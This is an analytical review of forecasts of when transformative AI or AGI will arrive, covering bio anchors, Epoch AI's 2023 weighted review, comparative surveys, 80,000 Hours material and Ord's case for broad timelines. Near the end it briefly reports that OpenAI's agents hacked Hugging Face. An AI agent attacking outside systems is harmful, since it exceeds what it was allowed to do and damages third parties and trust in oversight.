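In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of TAI by 2036 from 18% to about 35%. One of her reasons was that an AI able to automate AI research might be enough to start the transformation, a lower bar than she had pictured before. Karnofsky's row for biological anchors was therefore out of date within a year of his post.

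Spending on training has grown faster than Davidson assumed in his conservative case, in which the largest run in 2036 would use $100 million of computation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Outside estimates put the run at about 2 × 10^25 operations, about twenty times the figure for a human lifetime. The run didn't produce TAI, which counts against the idea that matching a lifetime's computation would be enough, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

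In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called Cotra's report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. He credited her with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress and with predicting the current AI boom. This is good evidence for her choice to measure computation, but weaker evidence for her dates, which also depend on how much computation TAI needs, and nobody will know that until someone builds it.

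Davidson's estimate falls over the same years. He calculated in advance that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%, because more trials would have failed, with fewer left before 2036. His rule ignores how much closer AI systems have come to human ability. He warned in 2021 that this made his near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same omission was a reason to think 4.6% was too low. Karnofsky's argument against Kokotajlo has also weakened, because companies now sell language models that do a living wage's worth of work each month writing and testing software.

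## Epoch's 2023 review and its weighted averages

Karnofsky never said how much each row of his 2021 table counted towards his headline estimate. In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) weighted each source by how much eight Epoch AI staff members said they trusted it. The median date was 2089 in the weighted average of models and 2045 in the weighted average of judgements. Neither date is Epoch's own forecast, because the weights measured trust in the sources and didn't necessarily match the staff's overall views.

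### What went in

Epoch chose sources that were explained in some detail and easy to summarise as probabilities by year. It included individuals' forecasts only if they were both explicit and influential. These rules excluded Kokotajlo, who had explained his forecast less fully, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the projection of explosive growth in Karnofsky's table, which Epoch thought had no explicit forecast. Kokotajlo expected TAI much sooner than Cotra and Karnofsky, the two individuals Epoch included, so leaving him out probably made the average of the judgements a little later.

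Five models and five judgements remained. The models were biological anchors, semi-informative priors and three that reviewers cite less often. The judgements were AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the Metaculus forecast as of 11 October 2022, a forecast by Samotsvety, Cotra's personal forecast from August 2022 and Karnofsky's headline figures.

Epoch kept the models and the judgements separate because a reader might use a model to form a starting view, whereas a judgement usually already reflects some of the models. An average of all ten would have counted the biological anchors model several times, since Cotra's personal forecast and Karnofsky's headline forecast both drew on it.

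### Three less familiar models

The insights-based model measures progress in AI by counting fundamental discoveries. Its builders listed discoveries at least as significant as LSTMs, a neural network design from the 1990s for handling sequences such as text, and fitted a straight line to the count since 1945. They then assumed a probability distribution for the share of necessary discoveries already made, and extended the line to estimate when researchers would make the rest. The median date is after the year 3000. Epoch AI points out that discoveries could come more slowly than the line predicts if researchers have already made the easiest ones, or faster if growing investment speeds up the work.

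The whole brain emulation model comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which estimates when someone could scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer. Sandberg's program simulated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, it drew at random how finely the copy must imitate the brain, how much a project could spend on computing (between $1 million and $1 billion) and how fast computing would get cheaper, then used these to calculate when the hardware would be good enough. It also drew a starting date within 30 years for serious scanning research, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

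Half of the successful runs reached emulation by 2064. Emulation never arrived in 20% of all runs, because Sandberg assumed that computing will eventually stop getting cheaper, and in those runs it stopped too soon. Epoch's row for this model gives 88% by 2100, using only the successful runs. Counting the failures would lower that to about 70%. With an older set of prices, 51% of runs failed, although the median for the successes was slightly earlier, at 2059. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that the version with those prices had the price of computing reach its floor too soon, by about 2040.

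Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model also doesn't directly estimate when TAI will arrive, because TAI doesn't require brain emulation. Epoch suggested treating its result as a rough latest date for TAI if machine learning and other approaches fail.

The phase transitions model builds on Hanson's history of the world economy, in which foraging, farming and industry each brought much faster growth than the phase before. The economy doubled about 8.9 times during foraging and 7.5 during farming, and it has doubled about ten times since industry took over. The model turns these counts into a probability distribution for the start of the next phase. Only two phases have ended, so the result depends heavily on the family of distributions the forecaster picks, and some families allow much longer waits than others. The forecaster must also estimate the chance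 that AI will cause the next phase, which the model's author put at 65%. Epoch classed the model as outside-view, but estimating that chance requires an inside-view judgement.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Samotsvety's forecast received more weight than any other judgement, and the group revised it for this review. The earlier version, Samotsvety (2022), came out in September 2022. For it, eleven members answered questions from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The foundation defined AGI roughly as AI systems that would transform the world as much as cheap AI able to replace all human labour. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest, which gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Members' answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%.

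Some members had joined through social connections, which made the group lean more towards effective altruism. As a check, the group published a separate result for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. They gave AGI a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years, somewhat lower than the full group's estimate, and a 77% chance by 2100, which was slightly higher.

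Epoch then asked for an update, and the group met on 21 January 2023. This time eight members forecast when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test. Samotsvety (2023) gives average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with an average median date of 2041. Six members gave medians between 2034 and 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060.

In four months, the group's probability of AGI by the early 2040s rose from about a third to about a half. The September figures imply a median around 2060, so the group's median date moved roughly 20 years earlier. Members had taken more time to think and had used the latest AI systems. They had also moved away from methods such as semi-informative priors towards thinking year by year about AI progress and what might slow it, including a war over Taiwan.

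Some of the shift may have other causes, because the group had also changed its definition, how it pooled answers and how many people took part. The new definition could push the date in either direction. A commenter on the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) argued that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy. The commenter added that a system could also pass the test but have little economic effect, for example because of regulation. Yagudin replied that the group had told members to follow the spirit of the definition and not its letter.

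Epoch first published its review on 17 January, four days before the meeting, and replaced Samotsvety's numbers soon afterwards. The review's current figures therefore include the shift but not the September forecast.

Samotsvety notes that its track record mostly comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that were resolved within 12 months. Another commenter asked for short-term forecasts about AI, which would have helped readers decide how far to trust the long-term ones. Yagudin had written some down but didn't plan to publish them on the forum.

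### Weights and results

The eight staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate and, for each judgement, the probability that the forecaster was well calibrated on this problem, meaning that events the forecaster gave a 30% chance would happen about 30% of the time. Epoch scaled each person's answers to add up to one and averaged them.

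| Source | Weight | 10% date | Median | 90% date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 2031 | 2052 | After 2100 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 2044 | After 2100 | After 2100 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 2060 | After 3000 | After 3000 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 2047 | 2064 | After 2100 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
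| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 2042 | After 2100 | After 3100 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| *Weighted linear average* | | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| **Judgements** | | | | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Cotra | 0.17 | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
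| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| *Weighted geometric mean of odds* | | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Epoch's staff disagreed most about how to weight the models, with one giving biological anchors 0.83 and another 0.14. They gave the brain emulation model little weight because recent AI progress has nothing to do with copying brains, and because the model's projections of computing power hadn't come true.

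Epoch staff rated Samotsvety and Metaculus highly because most of them knew both and trusted their forecasting. They disagreed more about the survey, the only source whose participants had chosen whether to reply to a mass invitation. The forecaster who wrote up Samotsvety's September forecast had ranked the sources differently on AI risk, placing people with good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on the question, such as Cotra, above the group's own average. The same forecaster gave Metaculus little weight, arguing that its users have reasons to make shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that under a fifth of those forecasting AI there had prepared as much as by reading one long report on AI risk. Epoch, by contrast, gave Metaculus more weight than Cotra.

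Three of the five judgements give at least a 60% chance by 2050, whereas none of the models gives more than 47%. Epoch took this as a sign that forecasters were using information or reasoning missing from the models, probably recent progress in machine learning. Epoch couldn't tell whether the forecasters had rejected the models or accepted them with different inputs.

### What the fitted curves added

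Few sources gave every figure in the table. To fill in the rest, Epoch fitted a gamma curve to the figures each source gave, as AI Impacts does for its survey respondents. Epoch warned that the results were partly subjective and would miss some of what the forecasters believed.

This can matter a lot, as Karnofsky's row shows. It gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2024 and 24% by 2030, though he stated neither figure. His earliest figure was "more than 10%" by 2036, which Epoch at first treated as exactly 10%. A reader objected that this would make the estimate too low, so Epoch dropped the 2036 figure and fitted the curve only to his figures for 2060 and 2100.

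The figures for 2060 and 2100 force the curve to rise steeply at the start. If the yearly chance of TAI were constant from 2023 and the total reached 50% in 2060, the total would reach about 76% by 2100. Karnofsky gave only 67%, so the yearly chance has to fall over time, and in a gamma curve that means it is highest at the beginning. The fitted curve gives about 30% for 2036, which is consistent with his "more than 10%" but higher than most readers would guess from those words. A more flexible curve, such as those Adamczewski used for the surveys, could have passed through 10% in 2036 as well as the two later points. The effect on the average is modest because Karnofsky's weight is only 0.12. For example, replacing his 24% for 2030 with 7% would lower the judgements' combined figure for that year by about three percentage points.

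The method also changed Samotsvety's forecast. In the comments on Yagudin and colleagues' post, Atkinson explained that he had fitted a curve to each member's answers and then combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds. The results were a little higher than the group's own in the short and long run, and a little lower in between.

The difference is larger at the ends. Every member gave a year between 2025 and 2028 for a 10% chance of AGI, but the combined curve reaches 10% in 2024. For 2100, the group's geometric mean of odds was 82%, and Atkinson's was 89%. Two members thought the chance of AGI would never reach 90%, because a catastrophe might prevent it. A gamma curve can't express this, since it always rises towards 100%, and the geometric mean of odds then gives extra influence to curves that are close to 100%. The 90% date of 2104 in Epoch's table is therefore too early as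 a summary of what the members said, since only two of the eight gave an earlier year.

### Checking the averages by hand

Epoch combined the models with a weighted linear average. Its reason was that each model starts from different assumptions, so the chance of TAI by a given year splits into parts:

P(TAI) = P(assumptions of model 1) × P(TAI if they hold) + P(assumptions of model 2) × P(TAI if they hold) + …

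The weights represent the chance that each model's assumptions are right. For judgements, Epoch used the weighted geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice for pooling forecasts, because each forecaster has already considered all the evidence.

For the judgements, the 2050 probabilities correspond to odds of 0.67 for the survey, 1.70 for Metaculus, 1.50 for both Samotsvety and Cotra, and 0.79 for Karnofsky. Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

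0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 ≈ 1.34

and odds of 1.34 are a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%. This matches Epoch's figure.

The same check fails for the models:

(0.50 × 47%) + (0.28 × 11%) + (0.03 × 8%) + (0.03 × 25%) + (0.16 × 8%) ≈ 29%

Epoch's table gives 27%, and rounding is too small to account for the difference. The rows also average to about 6% for 2030 and 51% for 2100, while the table gives 8% and 54%. The 2030 figure is the strangest, because one of the five models gives 8% for that year and the other four give less, so no average that includes them can reach 8%.

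Two of the printed weights are also slightly off. Epoch published the answers of all eight staff members, and their mean weight is 0.52 for biological anchors, not 0.50, and 0.14 for phase transitions, not 0.16. The weights for the other three models and all five judgements match to within rounding. Correcting the two weights raises the 2050 average to about 30%, further from 27%.

The most likely explanation is that Epoch averaged the fitted curves instead of the figures in the rows. A gamma curve can't match all three of biological anchors' probabilities. One of the closest, which starts in 2023 and has a shape of 1 and a scale of 48 years, gives 14% by 2030, 43% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 instead of 8%, 47% and 78%. If these replace the printed figures and the other four rows stay the same, the averages are 9%, 27% and 52%, close to Epoch's 8%, 27% and 54%. Epoch published its code in a notebook,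 so others can test this explanation.

A difference of a few percentage points can move the median by several years because the combined curve is so flat near 50%. It rises from 50% in 2089 to 54% in 2100, or about one point every three years. Using the 51% that the printed rows give for 2100 would put the median in the late 2090s.

### How much depends on the weights

Epoch AI warned readers to take the averages with "a large pinch of salt". The models' results differ so much that the averages are sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the method of averaging. Epoch expected this to be less of a problem for the judgements, which are closer together. The eight staff members' own answers show how much the weights affect the result. The last two columns here are linear averages of the printed model figures, using each person's weights.

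| Staff member | Weight for biological anchors | Weight for semi-informative priors | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 26% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 41% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 16% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 28% | 49% |

The median comes well before 2100 with the weights of staff members 1, 3 and 6, after 2100 with those of 2, 4 and 5, and at about 2100 with those of 7 and 8. The date of 2089 falls between these groups and depends on who happened to be on Epoch's staff in January 2023. One or two new colleagues could have moved it by decades. Epoch described its team as split between people who weighted inside and outside views equally and people who preferred the inside view. Staff member 5 fits neither description, because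 they gave 79% of the weight to the three outside-view models.

The judgements are much less sensitive to the weights. With any of the eight sets, the combined chance of AGI by 2050 stays between about 54% and 59%.

The choice of averaging method matters less than Epoch's warning suggests, at least up to 2100. This table shows the results of applying both methods to the printed rows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
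|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear average | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgements, linear average | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% | 88% |

The averaging method should matter far more for the centuries after 2100. In a linear average, the total stays below 90% until the probabilities from the slowest models get close to 100%, which is why Epoch's 90% date for the models is 3022. The 44 years between the two medians therefore come almost entirely from the difference in sources. Someone who wants a single date from the review has to decide whether to trust the models or the forecasters.

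### Readers' objections

Sevilla (2023) summarised the review on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Literature review of TAI timelines*. In a comment, Vasco Grilo pointed out the 44-year gap between the two medians, calculated that their midpoint was 2067, and asked whether Epoch had considered how to weight each type of source, but nobody answered. By Epoch's own reasoning, 2067 would be hard to interpret, since the judgements already take account of some of the models. 2045 is the better figure for a reader who trusts the forecasters to have done this well, while the model average is more useful to one who doubts it.

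Daniel Eth questioned the linear average because brain emulation is a separate route to TAI, and TAI arrives as soon as any route succeeds. His example was someone who expects brain emulation to take a moderately long time but thinks other routes could be either very quick or very slow. No fixed weight for the brain emulation model would represent that person's view. If the chance of success by 2050 is 47% through machine learning and 25% through brain emulation, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.53 × 0.75), or 60%, whereas any weighted average of the two falls between 25% and 47%.

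Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already cover brain emulation implicitly. The objection changes little, because staff gave Sandberg's model a weight of only 0.03. But it also applies to the formula behind the linear average, which is correct only if exactly one of the models has the right assumptions. Biological anchors and phase transitions could both be right, for example, if cheap computing produces the AI that starts the next phase of growth. Semi-informative priors fits even less well, because it is a starting point for updating, not a rival account of how AI will develop. The weights can therefore be at most a proxy for the probability that each model is right, which is how Epoch described them.

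Ozzie Gooen asked about evidence from financial markets, which he saw as the main argument that TAI is at least 30 years away. If investors expected enormous growth soon, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should already be high. Sevilla knew of nobody who had turned interest rates into a full probability distribution, though he thought someone could. Doing so would require assumptions about growth after TAI and about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Gooen suggested a simpler conclusion, such as a chance below 10% by 2030. Epoch's table therefore includes no evidence from markets. Including it might have lowered the table's near-term figures.

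Lizka, who selected the post for the forum's front page, wished it were easier to tell how independent the sources were. She assumed that the Metaculus forecast, for example, incorporated the others.

### After January 2023

Epoch wrote at the end that it hoped to return to the review when significant new models or forecasts appeared. This doesn't seem to have happened, apart from early corrections to the Samotsvety and Karnofsky rows. In August 2026 the page still used the Metaculus forecast from October 2022, when 314 people had contributed to it. Readers can change the weights with a tool on the page.

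Epoch then moved on to other kinds of work and built a model called GATE. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, groups GATE with biological anchors in its history of AI timeline forecasts. GATE estimates the computation needed to train AGI as Cotra did, but also allows for AI speeding up its own development. It extends one of the review's sources but doesn't weigh that source against the others.

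Epoch's staff also continued to disagree. In a later Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil, then a researcher there, and a colleague discussed whether AI would change the world mainly through superhuman researchers or through automating ordinary tasks. Erdil's median for when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year was about 2055 to 2060. His milestone is a change in the economy, so his date isn't directly comparable with either of the review's medians.

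## Reviews that compare groups of forecasters without averaging them

Epoch's two medians were 44 years apart, and the midpoint that Grilo calculated matched neither. Other reviewers have avoided such combined dates by presenting forecasts side by side and leaving readers to weigh them. This keeps forecasts of different milestones separate and shows how much people disagree. But the reviewer still chooses the sources and which point on each forecast to report, and either choice can make transformative AI seem decades nearer or further away.

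### Our World in Data's 1,128 people

*AI timelines* (2023), by Max Roser, founder of the research and data website Our World in Data, puts the forecasts of 1,128 people in one chart. They are 812 AI researchers from three surveys (by AI Impacts in 2022, Zhang and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues), 315 Metaculus users and Cotra. The chart places each researcher at the year by which they gave a 50% chance of human-level AI. It shows the Metaculus users' combined forecast, which was 2040 at the time, and Cotra's best guess of 2050, her range of 2040 to 2090 and the update she made in 2022.

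Many of the researchers did not name the year shown for them. In two of the surveys, about half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, so Roser's colleague Charlie Giattino had to calculate most of their 50% dates. The total of 1,128 may include some people twice, because all three surveys recruited through AI conferences.

In the 2022 survey, half of the researchers in the chart saw at least an even chance of human-level AI before 2061, and 90% saw at least an even chance within 100 years. The World Economic Forum republished the article as Roser's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), with a summary in which 90% believe the change is "plausible" within 100 years. Probably more than 90% held that weaker belief, since someone who gives a 30% chance also finds the change plausible.

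Roser had to pick one of several milestones from Gruetzemacher's survey. He chose AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, because it was closest to the definitions in the other two surveys. This made the chart more consistent and its dates later, since respondents expected the easier milestones decades sooner.

He left out two forecasts that he considered very different in kind, Davidson's semi-informative priors and *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Davidson's central estimate doesn't reach 50% this century, so it has no obvious place in a chart of 50% dates. The chart therefore omits the most cautious forecast in Karnofsky's table.

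Roser concluded that experts disagree widely, but that most "of those who study this question" see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years. That phrase overstates how much the sample had studied the question. Most of the 1,128 people in it were AI researchers answering a survey, and few respondents to AI Impacts' next survey had thought about the question extensively.

He also warned that people who know a technology well may forecast it badly. His example was Wilbur Wright, who said he had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, though the brothers flew in 1903. Muehlhauser's study of early AI forecasts includes many people who made the opposite error and expected the technology too early. A reader who saw those examples instead would take a different lesson from the chart.

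### Convergence Analysis and the added sceptic

In 2024 Zershaaneh Qureshi compiled a longer list for Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for several ways AI might develop. She collected surveys, forecasting platforms, a forecasting tournament, models and personal predictions. To find the personal predictions, she started with well-known people, looked for dates they had given in the previous few years, and checked the results for gaps.

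Many of the people had given no date, and most of those who had given one expected transformative AI soon. Qureshi suspected that her method was the reason. She was new to AI safety, and the people she had heard of first were those most worried about it. So she looked for sceptics and added Hanson, who thinks human-level AI is at least a century away.

A reader thought it odd to put Hanson beside top AI researchers and warned that the list leaned towards people in or near effective altruism, who are more likely than sceptics to put numbers on their beliefs. Qureshi agreed that the personal predictions should be treated with caution and said she didn't give every entry equal weight. Hanson appealed to her partly because he had offered rough numbers. Her table lists two other sceptics, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, as expecting AI at a distant but unspecified date.

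Qureshi's main finding was that most recent medians fell 10 to 40 years ahead, or roughly between 2034 and 2064. This count of medians leaves out sceptics who give no number, so it probably makes opinion look more uniform, and dates look earlier, than they are. It also obscures two of the newest forecasts on her list, from Metaculus users and from a model by Epoch, which had medians of 2031 and 2033, less than ten years away. Qureshi added that, much as Muehlhauser had noticed, people had for decades been predicting advanced AI in about 30 years, so the clustering might reflect habit.

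She also found it notable that two models with different starting points had medians only about 20 years apart: 2052 for biological anchors and 2033 for Epoch's 2023 model, the Direct Approach. Biological anchors used the brain as a guide, while Epoch estimated how much computation it would take to train a language model whose scientific papers nobody could tell from a scientist's.

Epoch's method starts with an ideal judge, who reads a text piece by piece until she is 90% sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. The better the machine, the more text she needs. Researchers had already measured how language models improve with more training computation, and Epoch used those measurements to estimate how much text the judge would need at each level of computation. Once she needs more text than an average paper contains, the machine can write papers that pass as human work. Real judges need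 more text than the ideal one, so Epoch also allowed for machines that could fool people with less computation. The estimate is an upper limit on the computation needed for machines to do science, because there may be ways to do it that take less computation than imitating scientists.

From there, the Direct Approach projects budgets, chip prices and algorithmic progress much as biological anchors does. Both models also assume that the current approach will produce transformative AI given enough computation. Doubts about that assumption apply to both models, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems.

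### Five groups at the 25% mark

Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, compared five groups of forecasters for 80,000 Hours, which later retitled the review *Shrinking AGI timelines*. For each group, he gave its strengths, its weaknesses and the year by which it saw a 25% chance of AGI. The first group, the leaders of AI companies, had been saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years. Todd converted this to a 25% chance by 2026 without explaining how. Another group was superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events, 33 of whom answered Todd's question in a 2022 tournament called the XPT.

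The median dates below come from outside Todd's table. He gives two of them elsewhere in the review. Samotsvety's is the average of its members' individual medians, and the superforecasters' comes from a reader's comment on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*.

| Group | 25% date | Median date | Main strength, according to Todd | Main weakness, according to Todd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | – | See the next systems first | Have reasons to hype their work |
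| AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | 2047 | Understand the technology | Gave inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | 2031 | Good at near-term forecasts | Unusually interested in AI |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | 2081 | Good at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | 2041 | Very strong record | Chosen partly for interest in AI |

Todd doesn't say why he used 25% instead of the median. He comes closest when discussing the surveyed researchers, where he argues that if 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wouldn't, you would act as if the risk were serious. A similar argument supports the 25% mark, because someone choosing a career may need to prepare for AGI well before it becomes more likely than not. The comparison is loose, though, because it concerns the share of experts who expect a disaster,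 whereas the table concerns the probability that a typical member of each group gives. Reorganising a career around a one-in-four chance can also be a much greater sacrifice than skipping a flight.

A table of 25% dates makes AGI look closer, and the groups more alike, than a table of medians would. Three of the five groups have 25% dates before 2030, but none of the four groups with a median date has one that early. The groups that expect AGI later also have wider forecasts, so moving from 25% to 50% adds 4 years for Metaculus, 12 for Samotsvety, 15 for the researchers and 34 for the superforecasters. The four groups' 25% dates span 20 years and their medians span 50. Roser had wanted forecasters to pay more attention to later dates, such as the year by which they were 80% sure.

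Todd's choice of groups also affects his comparison. He includes the superforecasters but not the AI specialists who took part in the same tournament. On another of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI existed by 2050, the specialists gave a 46% chance and the superforecasters gave 21%. Adding the specialists would have put another group nearer the early end, so leaving them out doesn't favour his view that AGI could come soon. He also has no group of economists, who might have told him more about when AI would change the labour market.

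80,000 Hours has updated the text but not all of the table. By February 2026 the Metaculus forecast had moved two years later, to 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, but the table still gives 2027 as the 25% date. 80,000 Hours also still states in the summary at the top that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. But Metaculus users had just lengthened theirs, and Todd gives only one forecast for the superforecasters, which can't show a change.

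He thought the dates the researchers gave in 2023 were already too late, partly because in 2022 they had expected AI to write simple Python code only around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. He correctly predicted that they would give earlier dates next time. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042.

### Whose opinion counts

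Todd opened *The case for AGI by 2030* with the forecasts of company leaders, and readers objected. One compared this to asking tobacco executives whether tobacco is safe. Todd replied that he was asking about capabilities, not harms, and that someone might reasonably ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years. The reader answered that carmakers also have reasons to exaggerate.

Another reader pointed to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In 2023 Amodei had said that something close to human level might be two or three years away, and about a year and a half later he still seemed to be giving the same estimate. Todd thought the first estimate was for a system that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and the second was for AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people. This is a fair reading of Amodei's words, though Todd also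 thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

The more serious complaint was that Todd gave expert opinion more weight when it supported his case. He gave little weight to the superforecasters because they had answered before ChatGPT, had made poor forecasts about computing power and had been chosen for their skill with near-term politics. He gave little weight to the surveyed researchers because they weren't trained forecasters. The reader asked why he had then quoted company leaders, who aren't trained forecasters either. Todd said that his argument didn't depend on them.

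Todd gives reasonable grounds for doubting each of the five groups. But the fault he finds most serious in the forecasts of later dates, their age, applies to any group that nobody has asked recently. Company leaders give new interviews constantly, while the XPT ran once, so comparisons of this kind will tend to have fresher forecasts from the people who talk about AI most. Todd concluded that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, while many expect it much later. He said he reached this view by putting some weight on every group, so he did average them, though in words rather than numbers.

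### Two accounts of the same year

On 29 January 2026, shortly before the February update, Rob Wiblin recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which he hosts. He tried to explain why forecasts had moved, comparing reasons instead of groups of forecasters. In early 2025, forecasters had begun to expect AGI sooner after OpenAI released o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of the year they had moved their dates later. The Metaculus date went from July 2031 to November 2033.

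Wiblin gave several technical causes:

- Developers had trained the models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. People had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as booking a flight, and it mostly didn't.
- More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there weren't enough chips to go on to 100 minutes for ordinary questions.
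- The new kind of training was very inefficient. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it might get a millionth as much from each unit of computation as earlier training did.
- Researchers find new improvements harder to discover as they use up the easy ones. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year, had left this out, and adding it moved their dates back by one to two years.

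Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation, because companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. He also noted that Epoch's index of AI capabilities had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A group of forecasters who expected rapid progress had been about right, on average, on the 2025 benchmarks but had greatly underestimated revenue, predicting $16 billion for three leading companies that reached $30 billion.

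By July, Wiblin thought the episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) described how programmers had begun trusting AI agents with whole projects in December, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He also withdrew much of his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that as models completed longer software tasks, their cost stayed at around 3% of a person's. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

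Wiblin's own forecast moved about a year earlier. This is how he described the chance of AI doing all the work of AI research and development:

| His reaction | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It would shock him | 2027 | 2026 |
| He could imagine it | 2028 | 2027 |
| It seemed plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

He still thought it might take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knew how many skills a system would need to improve itself without help, or whether training on checkable tasks would carry over to messy ones. Current models might lack some crucial ability, and a shortage of computing power might slow research even if AI did all of it.

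These are more useful than a list of dates to someone trying to understand the disagreement, because she can look for evidence on each one. The two episodes also show how much a reviewer's account can depend on the month. The new coding agents were already out in January, and Wiblin mentioned that many people thought they were changing things, but he gave them much less weight than he did in July. He published the second episode on 4 August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, but he had recorded it too early to take the attack into account.

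### Planning for a range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord instead argued that most people should stop trying to work out whether the early or the late forecasters are right and should spread their own probabilities over a wide range of years. He reasoned that informed people disagree so much that it would be overconfident to assume that those with other views are wrong, and that many of them also have wide forecasts.

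His best example is Kokotajlo, whom people usually place among those who expect AI soonest. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. A table using Todd's 25% mark would list him under 2028, even though he thinks this AI probably won't exist by then.

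Ord suggested that people could do worse than simply combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. This would be the same linear average that Epoch used for its models, but Ord wanted the whole curve and not its median. Averaging forecasts in this way adds the disagreement between people to the uncertainty each of them already has. With equal weights, the spread follows a simple rule:

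variance of the combined forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

If two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 5 years, and one is centred on 2030 and the other on 2050, the average variance is 25 and the variance of the means is 100. The combined standard deviation is therefore √125, or about 11 years, more than twice that of either forecast.

The width of the range therefore depends on which forecasters one counts as peers. Ord's main example of a late forecaster is Erdil, whose median for the automation of remote work was 2045. Including Hanson would stretch the range by a century or more. Ord also cited the curves in Epoch's 2023 review, all of which have 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. Cotra's interval is the narrowest, but she had published probabilities only for 2030, 2036, 2040 and 2050, and both ends of the interval come from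 the curve Epoch fitted.

Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, even if they consider it unlikely, and warns ministers against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal.

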